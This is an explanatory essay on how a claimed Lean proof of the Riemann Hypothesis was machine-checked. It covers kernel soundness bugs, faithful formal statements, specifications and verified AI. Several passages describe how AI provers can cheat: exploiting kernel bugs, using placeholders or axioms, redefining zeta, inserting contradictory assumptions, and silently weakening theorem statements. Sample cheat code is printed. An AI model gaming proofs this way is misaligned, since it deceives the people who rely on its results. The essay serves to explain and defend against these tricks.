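The proof was an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers who unpacked it counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, one for every 21 lines of code, and found no comments. The final theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis, stated in the form Mathlib already contained. Four more theorems state a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

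### How the checks proceeded

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard happened to suggest four questions to ask about any Lean proof produced by AI. One is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, which no program can decide. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches these questions to the checks that people then ran.

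When Lean compiles a file, it also runs its kernel on the proofs in it. Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled the archive first, followed by Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University. Dozens of other people then built it without errors and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. Compiling without errors is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because Lean also compiles this:

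```
theorem rh_cheat : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof that people use while they are still working on a file, and Lean gives a warning instead of an error. An author could also declare the Riemann Hypothesis, or something that implies it, as a new axiom and then prove the theorem in one line. The volunteers therefore searched the code for placeholders, new axioms and commands that bypass the kernel, and Maier reports that they found none.

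A text search can miss something, because a Lean file can contain a small program that writes more Lean code as it runs. A better test is to ask Lean which axioms a finished theorem depends on. For `rh_cheat`, the answer would include `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands in for the missing proof. Alpöge's five main theorems depend on three axioms, which are the standard ones in Lean:

- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, Lean may treat them as equal.
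- `Classical.choice`: if a collection isn't empty, a proof may pick a member of it without saying which one.
- `Quot.sound`: if a proof groups objects together as equivalent, it may treat the members of a group as equal. Someone who groups whole numbers by their last digit, for example, can then treat 7 and 17 as the same thing.

Most of Mathlib depends on these three axioms too, so a mathematician who rejected them would have to give up far more than this proof. The volunteers also confirmed that the Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, because somebody could have hidden an assumption in an altered copy.

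Since Lean code can run programs while it compiles, a malicious file could in principle tamper with the kernel that checks it. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a file that lists every definition, theorem and proof as plain data and contains nothing that can run. To check that the code hadn't interfered with the export either, Sutherland rebuilt the archive inside a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. The second export was identical to the first.

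Several kernels then checked the proof: Lean's own, nanoda (written in Rust), lean4lean (written in Lean), con-leche and con-ron. Mint, citing a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives run times from Sutherland's verification page. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, far less than nanoda. Five files hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit and reran them.

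A program called Comparator combines several of these checks. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes it as "a trustworthy judge for Lean proofs". The program needs a sandbox and an export tool, and it can run nanoda as well as Lean's built-in kernel. It also checks that the theorem proved matches the intended statement, so an author can't quietly substitute an easier one.

The table shows which checks had finished by each date, according to the joint statement and press reports on Sutherland's page. A check may have finished earlier than the date given.

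| Check | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation of all 175,187 files | No errors | 20 November |
| Comparison with Mathlib's statement | Two tools found a match | 21 November |
| con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s | 21 November |
| con-ron | Accepted | 21 November |
| nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s | 22 November |
| lean4lean | Accepted all files, five of them on a second attempt | 22 November |
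| Lean's kernel, one file at a time | Accepted | 22 November |
| Second build in a sandbox | Produced the same export | 22 November |
| Lean's kernel, full export, on Sutherland's page | No verdict yet | Still running on 22 November |

The last row seems to conflict with the joint statement of 21 November. According to Torres's summary, the statement said that Lean's kernel had accepted the exported proof. But menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that Sutherland's page still listed some full replays as running at 16:10 UTC on 22 November. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) names the run of Lean's kernel over the full export as one of them. The communities may have finished their own run on another machine, or the statement may refer to the check of one file at a time. Either way, "full confidence" was declared before some of the planned checks had finished on Sutherland's machines.

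It probably makes little difference to the justification. By the morning of 22 November, four kernels other than Lean's had accepted the whole proof and none had rejected it. Maier also mentions that somebody combined the proof with an older one to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors, and that the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. The combined proof presumably contained Alpöge's whole argument. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that anything "is fishy here is approximately zero".

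The nanoda run took at most 37 hours of computing time, summed over all its processor threads, while one person would need 24 years to read the code.

### Bugs in kernels

Lean's kernel is fallible, although Lean's website advertises that it "guarantees absolute correctness". Lean's own developers published several corrections in the summer of 2026. The bugs that matter here are soundness bugs, which let a kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who gets a kernel to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, can then prove the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation in a line or two.

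Patrick Hulin found one soundness bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In the notes to version 4.32.1, Lean (2026) explained that only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Anyone who checked an exported proof with Comparator was safe from it.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI. It contained no placeholders, but it exploited a gap in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a collection defined by listing the ways to build its members, and it is nested if its definition uses the type inside another one, such as a list. The kernel skipped some of its checks when such a definition included a parameter that had no effect. Three days later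 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, and the developers published a fix within an hour of his report, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The export did not eliminate this bug, so Comparator gave no protection unless users also ran an external checker. Nanoda didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean (2026) therefore advised people who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. After a wider review, Lean (2026) listed twelve changes to the kernel in version 4.33.0. Five fixed soundness problems, two of which had affected Comparator users.

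Errors can also occur outside the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "checked" proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The proof relied on a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and the company stressed that the kernel was not at fault. A user who looked only at the blue tick marks would still have believed that Lean had approved the proof.

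Other proof assistants have similar histories. The developers of Coq, which Gonthier used for the four colour theorem, reported in 2019 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. One of these bugs let users prove `False` with a type that had more than 255 constructors, because a fast evaluation routine mistook some constructors for others. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described how to derive a contradiction in Isabelle, another widely used system, by combining definitions that were circular in a way it didn't detect.

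For decades, these bugs mattered little in practice. The people who wrote formal proofs wanted true theorems and understood their own arguments, so they were unlikely to run into an obscure bug and even less likely to base a theorem on one. AI systems change this, because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof. Kumar's false disproof and the searches by Hulin and Trail of Bits all used AI. Maier adds that parts of Alpöge's code skip some of Lean's usual front-end checks, so the kernel is the only safeguard for those parts.

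Still, it would be odd if the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis depended on a deliberate exploit, because a system that could prove `False` could derive the hypothesis directly from it, without 819,000 theorems. An accidental exploit somewhere among those theorems is harder to rule out this way, and that risk is the main reason to want several kernels written by different people.

### Five checkers and one shared fault

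Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That sounds almost impossible, and it would be if the bugs were independent. Imagine five checkers, each of which accepts a false proof once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five accept the same false proof is

(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵,

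or one in a million billion. Now suppose there is also a probability of 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, that all five share a fault and accept the false proof together. This is a hundred billion times larger than the chance of five separate errors, so the total risk is 1 in 10,000 for all practical purposes. These figures are invented, but they show how little extra checkers help once a shared fault is the main risk.

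| Number of checkers | Risk if errors are independent | Risk with the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 909 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a second checker cuts the total risk by a factor of eleven, while adding three more cuts it by another 1 per cent.

Errors are less independent than one might expect, even when programmers work separately. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students working separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Individual versions seldom failed, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The students had apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

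The Lean checkers have more in common than those programs did. Their authors tried to implement the same logic, and some probably consulted Lean's kernel when the documentation was unclear. The external checkers read the same export format, so if the export tool left something out, they would all miss it. They would also accept a false theorem if Lean's three axioms and its rules contradicted each other. But nanoda didn't share the July bug, which is some evidence that rewriting a kernel removes faults.

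An adversary can make all the checkers fail together even when their bugs are unrelated. The calculated probability of 10⁻¹⁵ assumes that a false proof triggers a bug in every checker only by chance. But Kumar chose two unrelated bugs and wrote a proof that triggered both. Against someone who knows of a bug in each checker, the probability that all of them fail is close to 1. The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron are therefore more useful than another ordinary checker, because they are meant to rule out unknown bugs too.

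These numbers give the chance that the checkers accept a false proof, which differs from the chance that an accepted proof is false. Suppose that people submit 10 million claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis and only one in 1,000 is correct. The checkers accept the 10,000 correct ones and, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, also 999 of the 9,990,000 false ones. About 9 per cent of the accepted proofs would then be false. The real figure must be far lower, because almost all false proofs fail for ordinary reasons and never trigger a kernel bug. But the example shows why people should demand more of a checker when they expect most submissions to be wrong, or when an AI system can submit millions.

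### Faulty hardware

A correct checker can still give a wrong result on a faulty machine. Stray radiation sometimes flips a bit in memory, and some processors have undetected defects. In 2021 engineers at Google reported finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that silently got certain calculations wrong.

Random faults of this kind pose little threat to a long proof. If the proof is correct, a flipped bit will most likely crash the checker or make it reject a valid step. For a false proof to be accepted, the fault would have to occur while the checker was examining the false step and change exactly the result that should have stopped it. Equally unlikely faults would then have to occur on other machines. Since dozens of people built Alpöge's archive and got the same file, chance errors in the build are almost impossible.

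A design error that affects every processor of a certain model, like the one that made early Pentiums get some divisions wrong, is more worrying because rerunning the check on the same model would repeat the mistake. Using processors from different manufacturers removes most of this risk and is much easier than writing another kernel.

### Who checks the checker?

People who believe a proof because a program has checked it seem to need a reason to trust the program too. They could use a second program to prove the first one correct, but then somebody should check the second program, and so on without end.

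Randy Pollack addressed this worry in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998). He separated two questions that people often confuse: whether a file contains a derivation in some formal system, and whether the theorem at the end means what its author says it means. Pollack thought that only the first is a job for a machine. Answering it doesn't require trusting the large, complicated system in which the author wrote the proof, because sceptics can check the file with a small independent checker that they can read or write themselves.

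This makes what people have to trust much smaller, though it doesn't end the regress. A few patient programmers can check a kernel of several thousand lines. The kernel stays the same from one theorem to the next, so their work also counts for later proofs, whereas checking one long proof by hand does little to justify trusting the next one.

Formally verifying the kernel is a further step, but it has a limit. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A full proof that Lean's kernel never accepts a contradiction would show that Lean's logic is consistent, so nobody could write it using only that logic and its standard axioms unless the logic were inconsistent. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

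There are two ways to work around the limit, and John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, used both in 2006. First, he added an axiom about very large infinite sets to HOL Light and proved in the stronger system that the ordinary one is consistent. Then he used the ordinary system to prove that a weaker one, with no infinite sets, is consistent. The same limit applies to the soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron, which have to assume something beyond whatever logic they cover.

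In 2019, Mario Carneiro worked out how strong that assumption needs to be for the version of Lean in use at the time. That version's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when mathematicians add any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets too large for the ordinary axioms to produce. Most set theorists believe that it does, because they have studied these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. Mathematicians who write proofs on paper rely on the same kind of evidence from experience when they assume that set theory is consistent.

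A soundness proof does not cover the software and hardware that the checker depends on. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, so that it inserted a flaw into other programs. The flaw would not appear in those programs' source code. A kernel written in C++ and one written in Rust normally use different compilers, so one tampered compiler is unlikely to affect both.

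The size of a kernel depends partly on the choice of logic. HOL Light's kernel fits into a few hundred lines because its logic is simpler than Lean's. Lean's logic is more convenient for modern mathematics but needs a larger kernel. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was in the code for one of the more elaborate features of Lean's logic.

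## Whether the certified statement is the claim people care about

A checker certifies only the formal statement it is given. If Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis had contained a mistake, the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof would still have accepted it. Mathematicians would then have had very strong justification for a different claim, but none for the Riemann Hypothesis. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on how people can oversee AI systems, calls a valid proof of a wrong statement "worse than no proof at all", presumably because people stop looking for mistakes once they have a proof.

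The essay is still optimistic, because statements are usually short. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but anyone who lets a machine check it only has to confirm that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the intended claim. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which nobody has read, but the statement it proves is only two lines long.

### Reading the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean

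The hypothesis concerns complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and Riemann extended it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition, which Sutherland quotes, consists of six parts, in this order:

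- `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` introduces a name for a claim, without asserting that the claim is true.
- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function. The underscore means that this condition has no name.
- `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` excludes the trivial zeros. Since n can be 0, the first excluded value is −2. Without the minus sign the whole claim would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't 1/2.
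- `(_ : s ≠ 1)` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion: the real part of s is one half. If 1 and 2 were natural numbers here, Lean would round the result of the division down to 0. But the real part of s is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division.

A mathematician can read this in a few minutes, although she needs some experience of Lean to know about traps like the last one.

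David Loeffler left out the condition `s ≠ 1`, which looks unnecessary, when he first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) calls what followed a "somewhat embarrassing episode". A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib fills gaps with arbitrary "junk values", such as 0 for 1/0. The junk value for zeta at 1 had not been chosen deliberately. It resulted from a division by zero in an earlier step of the definition, and nobody knew what it was. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the value happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be trivially false.

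After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the first version was correct by luck. They warn that an AI system could exploit this kind of oversight, and that mathematicians might then believe it had settled a famous conjecture when it had settled only an uninteresting corner case.

A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Its definition goes through several other functions and is hard to read, but nobody has to rely on reading it. Mathlib contains a proof that `riemannZeta` equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function defined on the complex numbers except 1 has both properties. The two theorems therefore determine its value everywhere except at 1, which the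 definition of the hypothesis excludes.

Junk values can do more damage elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* explains why the company's collection of open conjectures in Lean omits the extended Riemann Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns Dedekind zeta functions, which extend the zeta function to other number systems. Mathlib defines them only as infinite sums, and Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. The functions in Mathlib therefore have false zeros, which make the obvious formal version of the conjecture easy to disprove.

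The conjecture is still open, according to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's generalised version covers only Dirichlet L-functions, a restriction that readers could easily miss in a headline about "the generalised Riemann Hypothesis".

### How a comparison tool finds an altered definition

An author who wanted to cheat could leave the final theorem alone and change a definition behind it. Suppose the code redefines the zeta function like this:

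```
def riemannZeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1
```

This function is always 1, so it has no zeros, and the statement that all its zeros have real part 1/2 is vacuously true. The proof would take about a line. Someone who compared only the text of the final theorem with Mathlib's would see no difference.

Comparator, the program that several people ran on Alpöge's proof, works from two files. The challenge file contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and it has to come from someone the user trusts. The solution file comes from the author. According to Reservoir, Comparator exports both files and checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in each. This includes the definitions those definitions use, and so on down to Lean's basic ones. In the example, it would reach `riemannZeta`, find two different definitions and reject the solution.

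The comparison also catches a trick that Rute (2025) mentioned on the Lean community's forum, in which an AI system puts contradictory assumptions before a theorem, where readers may overlook them. A theorem that assumes 0 = 1 is easy to prove and worthless. Lean treats such an assumption as part of the statement, so the statement no longer matches the challenge.

For Alpöge's proof, Sutherland used a challenge file with five statements that depended only on Mathlib. Its export was about 351 million bytes, less than 1 per cent of the size of the proof's export. The con-leche checker, which has its own comparison mode, went through 51,692 definitions and theorems in it and matched all five statements.

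Comparison works less well if the challenge leaves a blank for the solver. In Reservoir's example, the challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false, and the solver has to fill in an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver could fill in "the Riemann Hypothesis" and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Every check would pass, so Reservoir tells users to have a person or another program inspect what went into the blank.

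Comparator also can't check whether the trusted statement is right. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities as certifying "both the statement and the proof". Certifying the statement depends on the judgement of experts who had examined Mathlib's definition. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator but is flawed, either through a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to notice.

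### Robin's inequality as a further test

A statement that is hard to judge directly can be tested by what follows from it. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about ordinary whole numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The inequality is

σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n greater than 5,040.

At n = 5,040 the inequality fails because the divisors of n add up to 19,344, which is more than the right-hand side of about 19,237. It holds at n = 10,080, where the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878.

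Somebody derived this inequality in Lean from Alpöge's proof. It involves no complex numbers and no zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of zeta can't change its meaning. Robin proved that the inequality implies the Riemann Hypothesis, so a mathematician can get to the hypothesis without relying on Mathlib's statement of it. She still has to trust the formal definitions of divisor sums and logarithms, but these are much simpler, and she can test them on small numbers with a calculator.

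MathWorld gives a variant by Jeffrey Lagarias that has no exceptions. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that σ(n) is never greater than H + e^H · log H. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.3.

### Misstated problems

Few formal statements get as much attention as the Riemann Hypothesis. The benchmark miniF2F tests AI provers on 488 problems, mostly from competitions, that researchers translated into formal languages. One problem, from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all real numbers x for which √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. The answer is every x from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √31/8, or about 0.304.

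Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, calls the benchmark's version misstated and also says it is in "easy mode", because it gives the answer and asks only for a proof. She shows an AI system solving a variation that asks for a proof that any x satisfying the inequality lies in the given range. That is only half of the original problem, which also requires showing that every number in the range works. The system could also have proved the statement with a range that was far too wide, such as −1 to 3. In addition, the square root of a negative number is 0 in Lean, so x = −2 satisfies the inequality unless the statement excludes values that put a negative number under a root.

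Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh checked the whole benchmark in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) and found that the formal statement didn't match the English one in more than half of the problems. They counted simplifications as well as errors, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the statements were false or trivial. To measure how much the mismatches mattered, they had AI systems translate each problem from English and then prove it. The best published success rates were 97 per cent for translating and 69 per cent for proving, which would suggest about 67 per cent for the two together. When they gave credit only for proofs of the original problem, the combined rate was about 36 per cent, and it rose to 70 per cent after they corrected the benchmark.

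Experts make such mistakes too. The 2025 paper that introduced ReForm, an AI system for autoformalisation, reported that human experts had made errors of meaning in up to 38.5 per cent of the formal statements examined. AI translators have probably improved since then, but many of the statements used to test them are still human-written.

Errors in formalisation can be much more common among proved statements than among all statements. Suppose researchers formalise 100 open conjectures and accidentally misstate 10 of them in ways that make them easy to prove. If an AI system proves those 10 and 2 of the other 90, then 10 per cent of all the statements are wrong, but 83 per cent of the proved ones (10 of 12) are. An unexpected success on a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

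### Programs that come with proofs

For software, the formal statement is usually a specification of what a program must do. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a stranger's program safely. For example, a program might read one entry from a list of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1.

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy. Here it says that a program may read only those n entries.
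2. The stranger writes a program that takes a number i, tests whether i is at least 0 and less than n, and reads entry i only if the test succeeds.
3. A simple tool goes through the program and produces a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. Here the formula is "for all i and n, if 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n". If the program skipped the test, the formula would be "for all i and n, 0 ≤ i < n", which is false.
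4. The stranger proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The owner's computer produces the formula again from the program that arrived and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the program can run at full speed without supervision.

The owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or the network. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program is also safe.

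The stranger can't choose an easier policy either, because the owner writes it. But the policy covers only safety. Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select certain messages from network traffic. A filter that selected the wrong messages could still come with a valid proof that it never touched forbidden memory.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

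It is surprisingly easy to write a specification that is too weak. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in order. The system could return this:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. Lean accepts the proof of the theorem that each number in the output is less than or equal to every number after it, which is true of an empty list because there are no numbers to compare.

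The user can add requirements, but a program may still satisfy them without doing what the user wants. The table shows what a program could return for the input 3, 1, 1, 2 as the user adds each requirement.

| Added requirement | Output that satisfies all requirements so far |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | (empty list) |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
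| Every number in the input occurs in it | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Every number occurs as often as in the input | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

Only the last version requires the program to sort. Even that version sets no limit on running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers would satisfy it.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning it demands nothing. This happens when it applies only to inputs that can't exist, such as a list that is longer than itself. To detect this, users can look for an input it does apply to. They can also deliberately add a bug to the program and see whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the specification doesn't cover what they broke.

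### Verified programs written with AI

AI systems have greatly reduced the time it takes to write proofs about programs. The blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an experiment with CertiRocq, a compiler that its developers are proving correct. Opus 4.6, a Claude model, wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of the compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken the blogger several months by hand. The same post reports that a team at Microsoft used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a few weeks, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof.

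In a larger test, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean. The results are less reassuring when models have to write their own specifications. In *Verina* (2025), another benchmark, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of the tasks but an adequate specification for only 51 per cent. It proved just 3.6 per cent of its programs correct, though more recent results have made that figure obsolete. Stronger provers don't improve the specifications, and they are also better at proving that programs meet bad ones.

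A model may even change a specification as it works. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models can "silently weaken theorem statements" to make them easier to prove. The remedy, as in mathematics, is to set the statement in advance and have a program compare it with what the model proved.

For real software, people also have to connect the proof to the code that runs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) deals with cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. One tool translates the code into Lean, separate libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and AI systems search for proofs that the translated code matches the specifications. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but if the translation is wrong, the proofs are about a different program from the one that runs.

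A user who hears only that software is "formally verified" does not learn what the proofs assume. An Ethereum Foundation page lists the assumptions behind one project's proofs about SP1, a virtual machine based on the RISC-V standard for processor instructions. The proofs assume that Lean's kernel is correct, that the code was extracted correctly, and that the developers translated the official RISC-V specification faithfully. They also assume that certain lookup tables are right and that the mechanism connecting separately verified components works.

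### What verification proves about a neural network

Many AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, so there is usually no specification for the whole task. For example, nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a cat". Researchers therefore verify narrower properties, most often that small changes to an input can't change the label the network assigns.

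For example, a toy network receives the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and computes max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). It outputs "left brighter" if the first result is larger. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1, then a − b is always between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first result is at least 0.3 and the second is 0. This proves that the label stays the same for every input in the range, which testing could not show because there are infinitely many of them. If each pixel may change by up to 0.3, the proof fails because a could fall to 0.5 while b rises to 0.6, and the network would no longer output "left brighter".

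Larger networks are harder to verify because each max operation has two possible outcomes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 such operations, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their program ruled out most combinations without examining them one by one. Later tools use rougher estimates and can prove some properties of image networks with millions of learned parameters.

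In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter went further with a statistical method. They added random noise to many copies of an image and chose the label the network gave most often. With a network of about 25 million parameters, they could certify a correct label for 49 per cent of test images against any change smaller than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image would move each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each certificate had up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

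One obstacle is that large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Another is that someone would first have to define what makes an answer true or harmless as a formula over sequences of words.

Even when verification succeeds, stability is a weaker property than it sounds. A network that labels every picture "cat" passes any test of stability because its label never changes, just as a sorting program that always returns an empty list passes a check that its output is sorted. The distance between two pictures' pixel values is also a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Turning a photograph slightly may change nearly every pixel a lot, although people still see the same cat.

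### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose extending certificates to what an AI system does in the world. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

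Take an AI system that controls an insulin pump. The world model W might be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with a range of values for how sensitive different patients are. The specification might say that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day must be below 1 in 100,000. The verifier would then have to prove that

P(dangerously low blood sugar under w) < 1/100,000 for every patient w in W.

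The proof could be very long, since a program would check it. Doctors and engineers would have to audit only the model and the specification.

However, nobody can prove that the model itself is correct, as Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and only observation can show whether the symbols describe a patient. If the equations leave out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, a patient who drinks may collapse even though the certificate is valid. Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect enough detailed data to model the things people most worry about, such as the effects of a new molecule on the human body.

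Dalrymple and his colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model, but they argue that the model doesn't have to be exact or complete. Where scientists are unsure, it can include many possibilities, and the verifier must then cover all of them. Experts can examine the model and test its predictions. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch to a simpler backup if the two don't match.

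This is a good answer for an insulin pump, which has one job and a sensor that would detect blood sugar falling faster than predicted. It's less convincing when a disaster would be the first sign that the model is wrong. It also offers little for a chatbot that gives advice on any subject, because the world model would have to include how people act on the advice. But engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using models that they can't prove, and the proposal would at least force developers to write down their assumptions where others can criticise them.

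The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up to develop this approach. The original plan was to have powerful AI systems search for the proofs, without anyone needing to trust those systems, and to apply the approach to physical systems such as energy networks. By late 2025 the programme had shifted its emphasis from training specialised AI systems to mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs about them. Nobody seems to have applied the full scheme to a general-purpose AI system yet.

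### What a certificate could cover

| Output | What a certificate could show | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what mathematicians intend |
| A program | The code meets its specification for every permitted input | Whether the specification asks for what users need |
| A diagnosis | The conclusion follows from the recorded findings and stated medical rules | Whether the findings are accurate and the rules suit this patient |
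| A forecast | The probability follows from a stated model and data | Whether the model describes the world well enough |

For a diagnosis, the most useful certificates probably concern small parts of the output. If an AI system recommends a drug, a program can check that the dose is right for the patient's recorded weight and that the drug isn't on her list of allergies. Neither check would catch the mistake if a nurse entered the weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

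A forecast is harder to assess, even after the event. If an AI system gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the figure may still have been reasonable. People can only find out whether such figures are reliable by collecting many of them and counting how often it rained.

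## Checking a long argument by reading only part of it

People who can't read all of Alpöge's proof could read a random sample of it, as accountants do with invoices. Suppose one of the 17,374,215 lines were wrong. Someone who read 1,000 lines chosen at random would have about a 0.006 per cent chance of finding it. They would have to read half the proof to have an even chance, and that would take 12 years at ten seconds a line.

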